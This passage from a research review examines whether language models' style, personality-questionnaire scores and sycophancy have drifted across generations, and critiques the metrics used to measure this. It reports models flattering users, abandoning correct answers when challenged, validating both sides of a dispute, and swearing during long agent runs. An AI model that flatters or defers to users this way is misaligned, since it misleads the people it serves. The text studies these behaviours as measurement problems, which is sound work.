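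Gubailovsky's headline about ever-increasing flattery therefore overstates the evidence. Queen and Zou found growth in one kind of praise, but more than half of the findings in the same group expired. Conlon and Schwardmann's test of 54 models, described earlier, found no clear trend in first replies. An index that averaged the two habits could stay flat while both changed, which is one reason to doubt that a single sycophancy score can track them.

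### Why striking findings shrink

Researchers cite a finding partly because it is striking, and striking results are often partly due to luck. The team may have tested an unusually bad model or written an unusually effective prompt. When someone repeats the test more widely, the effect tends to be smaller even if nothing has changed over time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose ten teams each test a different model for the same habit. The average effect is 30 points, but one team finds 50, and its paper becomes famous. A retest on 20 typical models again gives an average of 30. The relative effect size is 30 / 50 = 0.6, so the effect appears to have weakened even though the average model hasn't changed.

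This problem is more serious for the 17 weakened findings than for the 22 expired ones. Selection alone could shrink an effect to a fifth of its published size only if at least four-fifths of the original result came from luck or an unrepresentative model. That could be true of a few small studies, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 22.

The slope of the trend line helps distinguish selection from real drift. Selection lowers the effect in every retested model, whatever its release date, so by itself it produces a flat line below 1, while real drift produces a slope. A finding that stays at 0.6 across the panel receives the same verdict as one that falls from 1 to 0.6, but only the second is evidence that models changed between 2024 and 2026.

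Queen and Zou answer such doubts with reproduction checks, which they present with their definitions of each metric. A check is most convincing when it reproduces the published effect on the same model the original paper tested, because a weaker effect in later models then cannot be due to a lucky first result or a mistake in rebuilding the experiment. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the best substitute is another model of the same age, but this cannot rule out that the original was unusual.

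Selection should have pushed the praise effect down too, so its growth is more credible. The growth could still be due to chance. Among 50 retests, a few may come out above 1 through noise alone, and looking only at the strengthened findings selects for striking results again. A second team could settle whether the growth is real by repeating the praise test with new texts.

### What one line through twenty models can hide

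A changing mix of models can distort a trend as well as an average. Suppose developer A's models give way in 60% of tests and developer B's in 20%, and neither rate changes over time. If the 2024 part of the panel has three models from A and one from B, its average is 50%. If the 2026 part has one from A and three from B, its average is 30%. The apparent 20-point improvement comes entirely from which developer released more of the later models. A panel with more small models in one year than another would have the same problem.

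The usual remedy is to give each developer its own baseline and estimate a common slope:

effect = baseline of the developer + slope × release date

The slope then depends only on changes between models from the same developer. A panel of 20 is small for this test, because estimating eight baselines and one slope uses nine of the 20 degrees of freedom for each finding, and a developer with a single model adds nothing to the slope estimate. A result that holds up under this test would be much stronger evidence of drift than one that appears only in the pooled line.

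Queen and Zou also acknowledge that a finding can expire while remaining strong in individual models, which the fitted line can hide. If one of the five newest models showed the full original effect and the other four showed none, their average e would be 0.2, low enough for the finding to expire even though people who use that one model would have seen no improvement.

To measure industry-wide drift, it is more useful to count the developers whose own models changed in the same direction. If each of eight developers were equally likely to move up or down, at least seven would move down only about 3.5% of the time. The count requires at least two comparable models from each developer. The 3.5% figure also holds only if the developers are independent, which they are not if they copy one another or buy ratings from the same firms.

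## Writing style and working habits compared between generations

Two research groups have scored enough successive models to check whether several developers' models changed in the same direction. One group compared chat answers, and the other studied records of agents at work. Neither relied on models' descriptions of their own personality, which poorly match how the models behave.

### Forty traits in pairs of chat answers

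Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same 500 English prompts, which came from users of Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena. They paired each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt and showed both to a grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of 40 traits, such as "has a friendlier tone", the grader picked the answer that showed more of the trait, or neither if the trait did not apply. The score for a trait is its strength:

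strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the grader picked one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. If p is the share of the grader's picks that went to the tested model, then κ = (p − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5).

Suppose the grader finds one answer friendlier in 200 of the 500 pairs and picks the tested model's answer in 120 of those. Then p = 0.6, κ = 0.2 and relevance = 0.4, so strength is 0.08. Subtracting losses from wins and dividing by all pairs gives the same result, (120 − 80) / 500 = 0.08. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model matches GPT-4o.

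Strength measures how often a model shows more of a trait, but not how much more. A model would score 1 on verbosity whether its answers were always one sentence longer than GPT-4o's or always ten times as long.

Findeis and colleagues compared model families by finding the largest gap between any two models in a family on each of 40 traits, then averaging those gaps. The average was 0.26 for three ChatGPT models and 0.13 each for Gemini and Claude, even though the ChatGPT models were released closest together. Four traits, all related to length and formatting, account for about two-fifths of ChatGPT's figure. For example, GPT-5 Chat used bold and italics far more than GPT-4o (0.69), and GPT-5.1 Chat used them far less (−0.50). The average ignores the direction of change, so a family that swings back and forth can score the same as one that moves steadily, which means the average measures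 instability, and drift is only one possible cause.

### Warmth, flattery and confidence

Four of the 40 traits come closest to warmth, flattery and assertiveness. The table gives their strength for each model, in order of release.

| Trait | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.3 Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | −0.17, −0.02, −0.09, −0.01 | 0.26, −0.18, 0.14 | 0.48, −0.10, 0.04 |
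| Compliments the question | −0.07, −0.02, −0.05, −0.01 | 0.20, −0.10, 0.00 | 0.55, −0.03, 0.03 |
| Agrees more with the user | 0.00, 0.00, −0.02, −0.01 | 0.00, −0.03, −0.01 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.03 |
| More confident statements | 0.00, 0.07, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.13, −0.12, 0.01 | 0.57, 0.41, 0.48 |

The gap on compliments between the highest and lowest model families shrank from 0.62 to 0.04, mainly because Gemini praised questions less often. Friendliness also converged across the industry, though the families moved in different directions. Claude became slightly friendlier, while ChatGPT and Gemini became less friendly.

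The families converged near zero, the level of GPT-4o's November 2024 version. That version was highly sycophantic in Cheng and colleagues' test, so a model that scores near zero may still flatter users.

The agreement row hardly changes, but this test could barely have detected a change. In a larger sample from the same source, the grader found the trait relevant in only 11% of pairs. At that rate, strength could not exceed 0.11 even if the tested model won every relevant pair. Also, nobody objected to the models' answers, so the comparison covers only one kind of assertiveness, stating views with confidence.

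Whether the results show an industry-wide rise in confidence depends on which model grades the answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, only the Claude family became more confident between its first and last model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same answers, all three families became more confident. Claude rose from 0.13 to 0.29, ChatGPT from −0.18 to 0.22 and Gemini from 0.07 to 0.27.

Confidence is hard for people to judge too. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. When both considered confidence relevant, they chose the same answer only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. The finding on compliments is more reliable, since both graders found large drops at Google and OpenAI and little change at Anthropic.

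The toolkit also provides some evidence on whether developers follow users' votes. In Chatbot Arena votes from mid-2024, people favoured longer answers (0.16) and more structured ones (0.17). OpenAI's chat models instead became less verbose, going from 0.23 for GPT-5 to −0.58 for GPT-5.3. A special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that appeared on Chatbot Arena in 2025 was more verbose than the public release (0.97) and complimented users more (0.92). Those differences are consistent with tuning for votes, but they cannot establish what Meta intended.

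Developers have since replaced all ten models in the family comparison. OpenAI has gone from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, so the table covers roughly a year of change that ended several releases ago.

### From 345,667 agent runs to six factors

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 agent runs from 21 public benchmarks. They removed unusable records and kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness, so the largest collections would not dominate. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, covering 12 kinds of task.

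The researchers calculated 318 features from each run. Of these, 107 describe language, and most of those are the share of words in a category such as pronouns or politeness, as counted by the dictionary program LIWC-22. The other 211 describe actions. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled passages in each step with categories such as planning, reasoning and executing, and the features record patterns in those labels, such as how often planning follows a check of earlier work.

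These features depend on the task and the harness as well as on the model. For each one, Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects equation:

yᵢ = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the value for run i, μ is a baseline, α and β are the effects of the task and the harness, γ is the model's own effect and eᵢ is whatever remains. The researchers then subtracted the two unwanted effects and added back their average across all runs, c:

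adjusted yᵢ = yᵢ − (α + β) + c

Suppose 30% of the actions in a run are planning. If the task adds 4 percentage points, the harness adds 10 and the average offset is 5, the adjusted value is 30 − 14 + 5 = 21%.

The equation includes the γ term because some harnesses run mostly one model. Without it, the estimated effect of such a harness would include that model's habits, and the adjustment would subtract them. The equation assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If a harness made new models plan much more and left old ones unchanged, part of that difference would remain after the adjustment and look like a change between generations.

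Three filters then removed features that did not behave like traits:

- **Stability.** The researchers split the runs for each model and task into two random halves and correlated the averages. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, 2r / (1 + r), the result had to reach 0.7.
- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that scored high on one kind of task had to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
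- **Discriminability.** Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the variation in the feature.

The number of features fell from 318 to 179, then 118, then 79. The last threshold is low enough that politeness passed with 13%. Most of the variation in politeness was between runs of the same model, so a single polite or curt run is weak evidence about the model.

Factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six factors. The last column gives each factor's correlation with release date.

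| Factor | What raises the score | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next move at almost every step | +0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analysing each result before acting | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Full sentences, with articles, pronouns and auxiliary verbs | −0.36 |
| Responsible | *We*, *you*, *please*, *thanks* | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Phrases such as "let me check" and "Great" | −0.53 |
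| Absolutist | *Not*, *never*, *all*, *always* | −0.06 |

All but the last of these correlations are statistically significant. The strongest is for "responsible", which declined in later models, with release date accounting for 46% of the variation between models (0.68² ≈ 0.46).

### The same change at nine developers

A pooled correlation can come from a changing mix of developers, but Zhao and colleagues also published every model's scores, which allows a check of each developer separately. The "responsible" score fell between the first and last generation at all nine developers with models from more than one generation (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, MiniMax, Moonshot, OpenAI and Zhipu). If each developer's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all nine would move in the same direction only about 0.4% of the time.

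The "energetic" score fell at eight developers and barely moved at Meta. The "planful" score rose at seven, stayed level at Zhipu and fell at Google, so it is weaker evidence of a common direction.

Comparing only the first and last generations obscures the size and timing of the changes. Moonshot's "responsible" score fell by just 0.2 standard deviations, while Anthropic's fell by about 5. At OpenAI, most of the fall came between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the score rose from 0.58 for GPT-5 to 0.93 for GPT-5.6. Some of the first and last models also differ in size, and the developers may not be independent of one another. Even so, this result fits the definition of industry-wide drift better than anything in the chat comparison, although it is harder to determine what has drifted.

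### What the factor names hide

Zhao and colleagues named the factors only after finding them, and each name covers a mixture of counts. The "talkative" factor measures the form of sentences, not how much a model writes. The "responsible" score also falls when a model writes *I* more often and uses more words that express certainty. Another researcher might have named this factor "assertive", after its opposite end, and reported that agents are becoming more assertive. Under either name, the score would not show how an agent treats a user who is wrong.

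The language features also combine messages to users with the model's written reasoning. If newer models write more reasoning, *please* and *thanks* will make up a smaller share of their words even if their messages are just as polite. Counting the two kinds of text separately would show how much of the decline this explains.

"Planful" has a more accurate name but depends on less reliable labels. A person found planning in 11 of 56 steps, while GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22 of the same 56. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.22. Random labelling errors would tend to weaken a real trend, but if newer models state their plans in phrases that the grader detects more easily, part of the trend could come from the grader.

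Models that planned more also completed more tasks (r = 0.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning helps, and it may, but newer models generally plan more and are more capable, which would produce the same correlation even if planning did nothing. They also suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, plan-driven execution over conversation. This fits the pattern, but they did not test it. Scoring the same model before and after agent training would be one way to test it.

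### Swearing, a trait that needs no grader

Counting words from a fixed list avoids disagreement between graders. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) reports a search for swear words in the reasoning and messages of 102 models, across 200,353 agent runs on 21 benchmarks. Fourteen models swore, and all were released on or after 16 July 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.2% of its runs, mostly because it wrote "wtf".

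The best evidence of a change between generations comes from running both versions of a model on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs, compared with none of 198 for its predecessor from April, V2.5 Pro.

When a model swears rarely, a record with no swearing is weaker evidence that it never swears. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 swore in 0.05% of its runs. The 21 older models with long records averaged about 1,800 runs each, and a model swearing at GLM's rate would have a 40% chance of getting through that many runs without swearing. Together, though, the older models completed 38,080 runs, and at GLM's rate about 19 of those would have contained swearing. The older group as a whole did swear less, although Vals AI notes that newer models wrote far more, which gave them more chances to swear.

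Swearing is new but not industry-wide. Of the 58 models released since mid-July, 44 never swore, and only four swore in more than 1% of runs. Fireworks built one of those four, Ember-1, from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of runs and K3 in 0.5%. Because the two models share an origin, a panel that treated Fireworks and Moonshot as independent developers would count that origin twice.

Even a simple word count requires choices about what to count. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an earlier study of a model from Thinking Machines, found the word "fuck" 316 times in 2,655 runs, but 241 of those came from two runs that had gone out of control. Counting the runs that contain the word, instead of every use, keeps such cases from dominating the result. The count also excluded the name of the programming language "brainfuck" and any censored spellings, one of which the model wrote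 787 times in a single run.

The swearing rate also depends on the task. Inkling 2 Small never swore in runs of fewer than 100 steps, but it swore in 29 of 370 runs of at least 500 steps. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that 12% of runs with swearing succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. Long, difficult tasks would make both swearing and failure more likely, so a harder benchmark could raise the swearing rate of an unchanged model. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals reports, suspects that developers now train models on harder tasks, but says he does not fully understand the cause of the increase in swearing.

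The count also shows that a factor's name can be broader than what the factor measures. Kimi K3 has the second-lowest "energetic" score among Zhao and colleagues' 80 models, yet in one run it wrote "STILL 8!!! WTF". The score rises with positive interjections, so a model can score low and still write in capitals when a task goes wrong.

### Whether chat and agent work can drift apart

Claude may have drifted in opposite directions in chat and agent work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.7 appear in both the chat comparison and the agent records. In chat, both graders rated Opus 4.7 as friendlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.16 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.42. In agent work, "responsible" fell from 0.84 to −1.23 and "energetic" from 1.09 to −1.00.

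The contrast is more specific for personal pronouns, which both studies measured. In chat, Opus 4.7 used more of them than 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.12 on the strength scale. In the agent records, pronouns count most heavily towards "energetic", the factor that fell by about two standard deviations.

Training could produce such a split if a developer rewarded friendly conversation in chat and fast completion in agent tasks, where users may never read most of the text. The split could also come from the measurements, since the agent records include reasoning and the chat comparison covers only answers. A researcher could check by giving both models chat and agent tasks and counting the same words in messages addressed to the user.

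Gemini's friendliness in chat and both of its agent factors fell between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so it does not show the same split. OpenAI's models provide no evidence either way, because Findeis and colleagues tested separate Chat versions that are not in the agent records.

Swearing may also differ between settings. Models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 33 graded runs, but never in a message to the user. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes more swearing in ChatGPT, but this is one writer's impression of one product. Comparing the two settings would require a count of swearing in chat replies using the same word list.

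## Personality questionnaires and an apparent five-year trend

Researchers have also given language models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. These need no autograder because the model answers by choosing a number or an option. Published scores go back to models from 2019 and appear to show a five-year trend toward socially desirable answers. Changes in the tests and in the kinds of models that took them could explain much of this trend.

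### Thirty-one models and a rising line

Most of this work uses the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, collected Big Five scores from earlier papers for 31 models released between October 2019 and November 2024. They rescaled each trait to run from 0 to 1 and combined the five into one score for social desirability bias, the tendency to present oneself in ways that win approval:

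SDB = (O + C + A − N − E + 2) / 5

Each letter stands for a trait. The formula counts neuroticism and extraversion as undesirable, although many people would see extraversion as a virtue.

The score rose by 0.047 a year, which takes the fitted line from about 0.49 to 0.72. Conscientiousness rose fastest, by 0.077 a year, followed by agreeableness at 0.058. Neuroticism fell by 0.055 a year, and extraversion showed no significant change.

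Cadei and Internò suspect a feedback loop in which human raters reward agreeable answers, people's conversations with models enter the training data of later models, and each generation learns from text that is already agreeable. They cannot test this explanation because their data include nothing about what each model was trained on.

### What changed besides the models

The scores come from partly overlapping tests, sometimes run under different setups. Cadei and Internò acknowledge this and say a more robust study would give every model the same tests with the same prompts. Their published data show how much the choice of test could matter.

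| Test | Models from 2019–2022 | Models from 2023–2024 | At or above the midpoint on extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Personality Inventory | 4 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Big Five Inventory | 3 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| TRAIT | 0 | 15 | 2 of 15 |

The first three tests mostly ask how well a statement describes the model, on a five-point scale. TRAIT instead describes a situation, such as watching an emotional play with a reserved companion, and asks the model to choose among four pieces of advice. On a 0-to-1 scale, models that took TRAIT score on average about 0.25 lower on extraversion than models from the same two years that took the other tests. Because the formula subtracts extraversion and divides by five, that gap adds 0.05 to the social desirability score, slightly more than a year of the reported rise. No model from before 2023 took TRAIT, so the test raises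 only later models' scores.

The fitted line also starts at 0.488, almost exactly where a model that answers at random would score. Random answers land near the middle of every trait, which gives (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 2) / 5 = 0.5. GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model from the research group EleutherAI, scored between 2.98 and 3.05 out of 5 on conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Part of the rise may therefore reflect models learning to answer a questionnaire coherently.

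GPT-NeoX and three other early models were only pretrained, while most of the later ones were also post-trained. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, which described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. The growing share of post-trained models would therefore by itself produce part of the trend. It doesn't explain all of it, since the comparison found no significant change in conscientiousness, the trait that rose most steeply.

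The best evidence for a real change comes from four OpenAI models that one research team tested with the Big Five Inventory. Conscientiousness rose from 3.19 for GPT-3 to 3.41 for InstructGPT, 3.65 for GPT-3.5 and 4.15 for GPT-4. The test and the developer stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase. But the series ends in March 2023 and covers the years when OpenAI turned a text predictor into an assistant, which is a one-time step for a developer. Among the 15 models tested with TRAIT, conscientiousness did not rise with release date, but their releases span only 15 months, which is too short to rule out the reported slope.

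The regression also treats four versions of Mistral-7B as independent models, which makes the trend look more certain than it is.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Even if every model had taken the same questionnaire, a model's score could reflect a habit of choosing high numbers. Psychologists detect such habits by wording some items in the opposite direction. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" (a forward-keyed item) raises the score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" (a reverse-keyed item) lowers it. A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

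Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this idea into an equation for each answer x:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait. The keying k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, and b is the response bias, a pull toward high or low numbers whatever the item asks. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise:

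forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Suppose the midpoint is 3. An anxious person with θ = 4.5 and no bias averages 4.5 on forward items and 1.5 on reverse items, and a calm person with θ = 1.5 does the opposite. Across people who differ only in the trait, a high forward mean goes with a low reverse mean, so the correlation is negative. Now take two models with the same trait, θ = 3, and biases of +1 and −1. The first averages 4 on both kinds of item and the second averages 2 on both, so the correlation is positive. In general,

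covariance of the two means = variance of b − variance of θ

and the sign of the correlation shows which source of variation is larger.

The researchers gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open-weight, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Under this equation the two means vary equally, so the share of variation due to response bias is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of +0.68 gives 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Over all five traits, response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

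Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding those models only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Models handle negation badly, which could make them misread reverse-keyed items such as "I am not easily bothered". Limiting the reverse-keyed items to those without negation barely changed the result.

Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists often use to judge a scale, would not have revealed the problem. It is high when a scale's items rise and fall together. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, bringing the total to 29 instruments. On the instruments with almost no reverse items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as excellent. On balanced instruments the consistency disappeared, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. A drift index made only of forward items could therefore look highly reliable while measuring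 mostly bias.

Replacing statements with choices does not solve this problem. In a lottery task where option B is always the risky one, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker. An autograder that chooses between answer A and answer B could have the same bias, so researchers should show it each pair in both orders.

The figures for leading models are less certain because the panel included only ten proprietary models, too few to analyse separately with confidence. These were less biased than the open-weight models, averaging 0.23 against 0.48 on the paper's index of bias across instruments. The average person scored 0.09. Among the open-weight models, bias was only slightly lower in larger models.

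Meyer and colleagues did not retest the five-year trend, but their method could have detected the pattern it would produce. A model that gave socially desirable answers would agree with flattering statements and reject unflattering ones, so the equation would show a shift in its traits but no change in its bias. Instead, models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. This is evidence against a strong common pull toward desirable answers, at least in a panel of mostly open-weight models.

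### How bias can create a false trend

Once the reverse items have been flipped so that a high score always means more of the trait, a questionnaire's average is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

where p is the share of reverse-keyed items. The following numbers are an illustration. The midpoint is 3, the trait stays at 3 in both generations, and the bias falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as models improve.

| Share of reverse items | Older generation | Newer generation | Apparent change |
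|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.20 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 3.32 | 3.08 | −0.24 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| All | 2.20 | 2.80 | +0.60 |

If the questionnaire measured agreeableness, two research groups could test the same unchanged models and one could report that they were becoming less agreeable while the other reported that they were becoming more so. Only the balanced version of the questionnaire would correctly show no trend.

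Some real models favour high numbers and others favour low ones, so their biases partly cancel in an industry average. If half the models had a bias of +0.8 and half had a bias of −0.8, and every bias shrank to 0.2 in size, the average forward-keyed score would stay at 3. The gap between the two groups would still narrow from 1.6 points to 0.4, which a researcher could mistake for developers' models converging on one personality. The average would move if the positive and negative biases did not balance, or if models that favour high numbers replaced models that favour low ones.

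A bias can also change while related behaviour stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated several influences on a model's yes-or-no moral verdicts. In one case, one influence halved over seven weeks while a related one stayed the same to three decimal places. These were pilot observations on few items, but they show why a study should report such influences separately.

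### Agreeable answers and sycophantic behaviour

A balanced questionnaire removes response bias, but its score may still be only weakly related to how a model treats users. Han and colleagues gave questionnaires to 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then observed them in tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking, social bias and honesty.

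Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour in a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82%, so the mismatch may shrink in some larger models.

The researchers also instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona and checked which measurements revealed the instruction. Self-reported agreeableness revealed it clearly (a coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001), but sycophancy did not (0.03, p = 0.67). The sycophancy result varied with the wording of the persona, however, and was significant in at least one version.

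An industry-wide rise in agreeableness scores would therefore be weak evidence that models had started to give in to users. However, an instruction changes a model much less than training does, and training might alter self-description and behaviour together. Cadei and Internò cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic also made them more sycophantic.

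Kaplan rejects self-report for the more basic reason that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters whose change is in question, so it cannot be independent evidence of that change. This is a good reason not to take the description as true, but a change in the description is still a change in the model's output, and a researcher can record it as one.

### Moral values across editions

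Researchers have also commonly used questionnaires and similar tests to study models' moral values. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Comparing editions of the same model is a better way to detect drift than fitting one trend line to 31 mostly unrelated models. But Kaplan notes that Naser does not report the measurement's resolution, which is the smallest change it could reliably detect. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell a small moral shift from the variation between two runs of one edition.

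Growing capability also complicates such comparisons. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested models from most major developers using moral foundations theory, which divides moral judgment into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. More capable models differed more from one another and from a representative sample of people. A decline in response bias alone would bring models' scores closer together, so it cannot easily explain this result. The differences may be real, but they may not result from any decision by developers to change their models' values.

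### What questionnaires can still contribute

Questionnaires suit a first check for change because they take few resources to run and are easy to repeat exactly. Developers withdraw old proprietary models, but anyone who has the parameters of an open-weight model can still run it. A researcher could give one balanced questionnaire to GPT-Neo, the early Llama and Mistral models and their successors, analyzing pretrained and post-trained versions separately. This would directly test the five-year trend, at least for open-weight models.

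Such a study should publish a trait estimate and a bias estimate for each model. The trait estimate is the midpoint of the scale plus half the difference between the forward and reverse means. The bias estimate is the average of the two means minus the midpoint. With a midpoint of 3, a forward mean of 3.8 and a reverse mean of 3.4 give a trait estimate of 3.2 and a bias estimate of 0.6. The bias is also worth tracking because it could distort the results when people use the model to fill in surveys or rate texts.

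Many existing questionnaires have few reverse items, and good ones are hard to write. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, reversing the answer scale on half of the items, but no one has yet tested whether this separates trait from bias. They also point to tests designed for language models. In one, models judge more than 100,000 words, and each model's consistent leanings are separated from its reactions to particular words. Another infers a model's position from its open-ended replies to many paraphrases of a political statement.

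Researchers could then use a shift in scores on a balanced questionnaire to decide which trait to examine in conversation. If agreeableness scores rose for most developers' models, for instance, they could test whether those models had also become quicker to abandon a correct answer or to praise poor work.

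## Whether sycophancy can be reduced to one number

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a large fall in sycophantic replies. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still found a high rate in the same model's replies to requests for personal advice. Both results can be correct because the two tests count different behaviours. Anyone who builds an industry index has to choose among these behaviours or combine them, and that choice can decide whether the index rises or falls.

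### What researchers call sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 as one example of a wider problem. It reviews 70 papers on AI sycophancy and sorts the behaviours by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. The table gives the number of papers that covered each behaviour, and some papers covered several.

| What the model defers to | Openly | Indirectly |
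|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | Drops a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| An opinion | Adopts the user's view (30) | Leaves out alternatives in a way that favours the user's view (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises the user or their work (12) | Lowers its standards for the user (1) |
| The user's feelings | Endorses a reaction whether or not it is warranted (11) | Holds back feedback that might hurt (5) |

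The team then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). All had written on sycophancy or a related topic, and 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems. The researchers gave the highest average rating, 2.13, to dropping a correct answer after pushback. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Indirect deference to the user as a person, such as a deferential tone, averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

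Individual experts disagreed a great deal. The reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but the reliability of the average of all 106 was 0.960. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula:

106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.96

Averaging ratings from so many experts gives a stable ranking even if any two of them often disagree. A benchmark usually comes from a single team, so its definition of sycophancy may differ a lot from another team's. Some of the disagreement between experts may only be about strictness, because this kind of reliability also falls when one expert consistently gives higher ratings than another.

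Ye and colleagues also checked whether one underlying dimension could explain the experts' ratings, and it fitted poorly. Whether one number can summarise models depends on whether the behaviours rise and fall together in models, which a survey of experts' opinions cannot establish.

### What ELEPHANT and SycEval count

ELEPHANT covers four behaviours. Validation means reassuring users about their feelings or point of view, and indirectness means hedging where clear guidance is possible. Framing means accepting the assumptions built into a question. For these three, GPT-4o labels each reply yes or no, and the score is usually

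score = model's rate − human rate

On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, a score of 50 points.

The fourth behaviour is siding with the user, whichever side of a dispute they are on. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In 48% of these pairs, models told both narrators that they were not in the wrong. This test avoids arguments about values because a consistent judge would support only one side.

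Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT can count warranted warmth as a failure. Telling a grieving user that their sadness is understandable is validation, and so is telling a bully that their anger is understandable. Subtracting the human rate helps only if the people compared showed the right amount of warmth. When the poster was at fault, the human rate comes from top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than good advice should be.

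In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows their method, explains that if the first answer was correct, a language model invents a plausible wrong answer for the rebuttal and fabricates support for it. If the first answer was wrong, the rebuttal argues for the correct one, also with fabricated support.

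In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, made up of "progressive" changes to a correct answer (43.52%) and "regressive" changes to a wrong one (14.66%). About three-quarters of the sycophantic changes therefore left the user with the right answer. Some of those changes may still be deference, because the model accepted made-up evidence, but few users would want it to keep the error. The labels are also easy to confuse. Ye and colleagues describe progressive changes as agreement with incorrect rebuttals, the opposite of the original definition.

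Counting both kinds of change makes the total depend on knowledge. Suppose a model gives up 20% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones when challenged. If it starts with 40% correct, its total is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56%

If a later version starts with 80% correct and reacts to challenges in exactly the same way, the total is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

An index built on this total would report a large fall in sycophancy when the model had only learned more facts.

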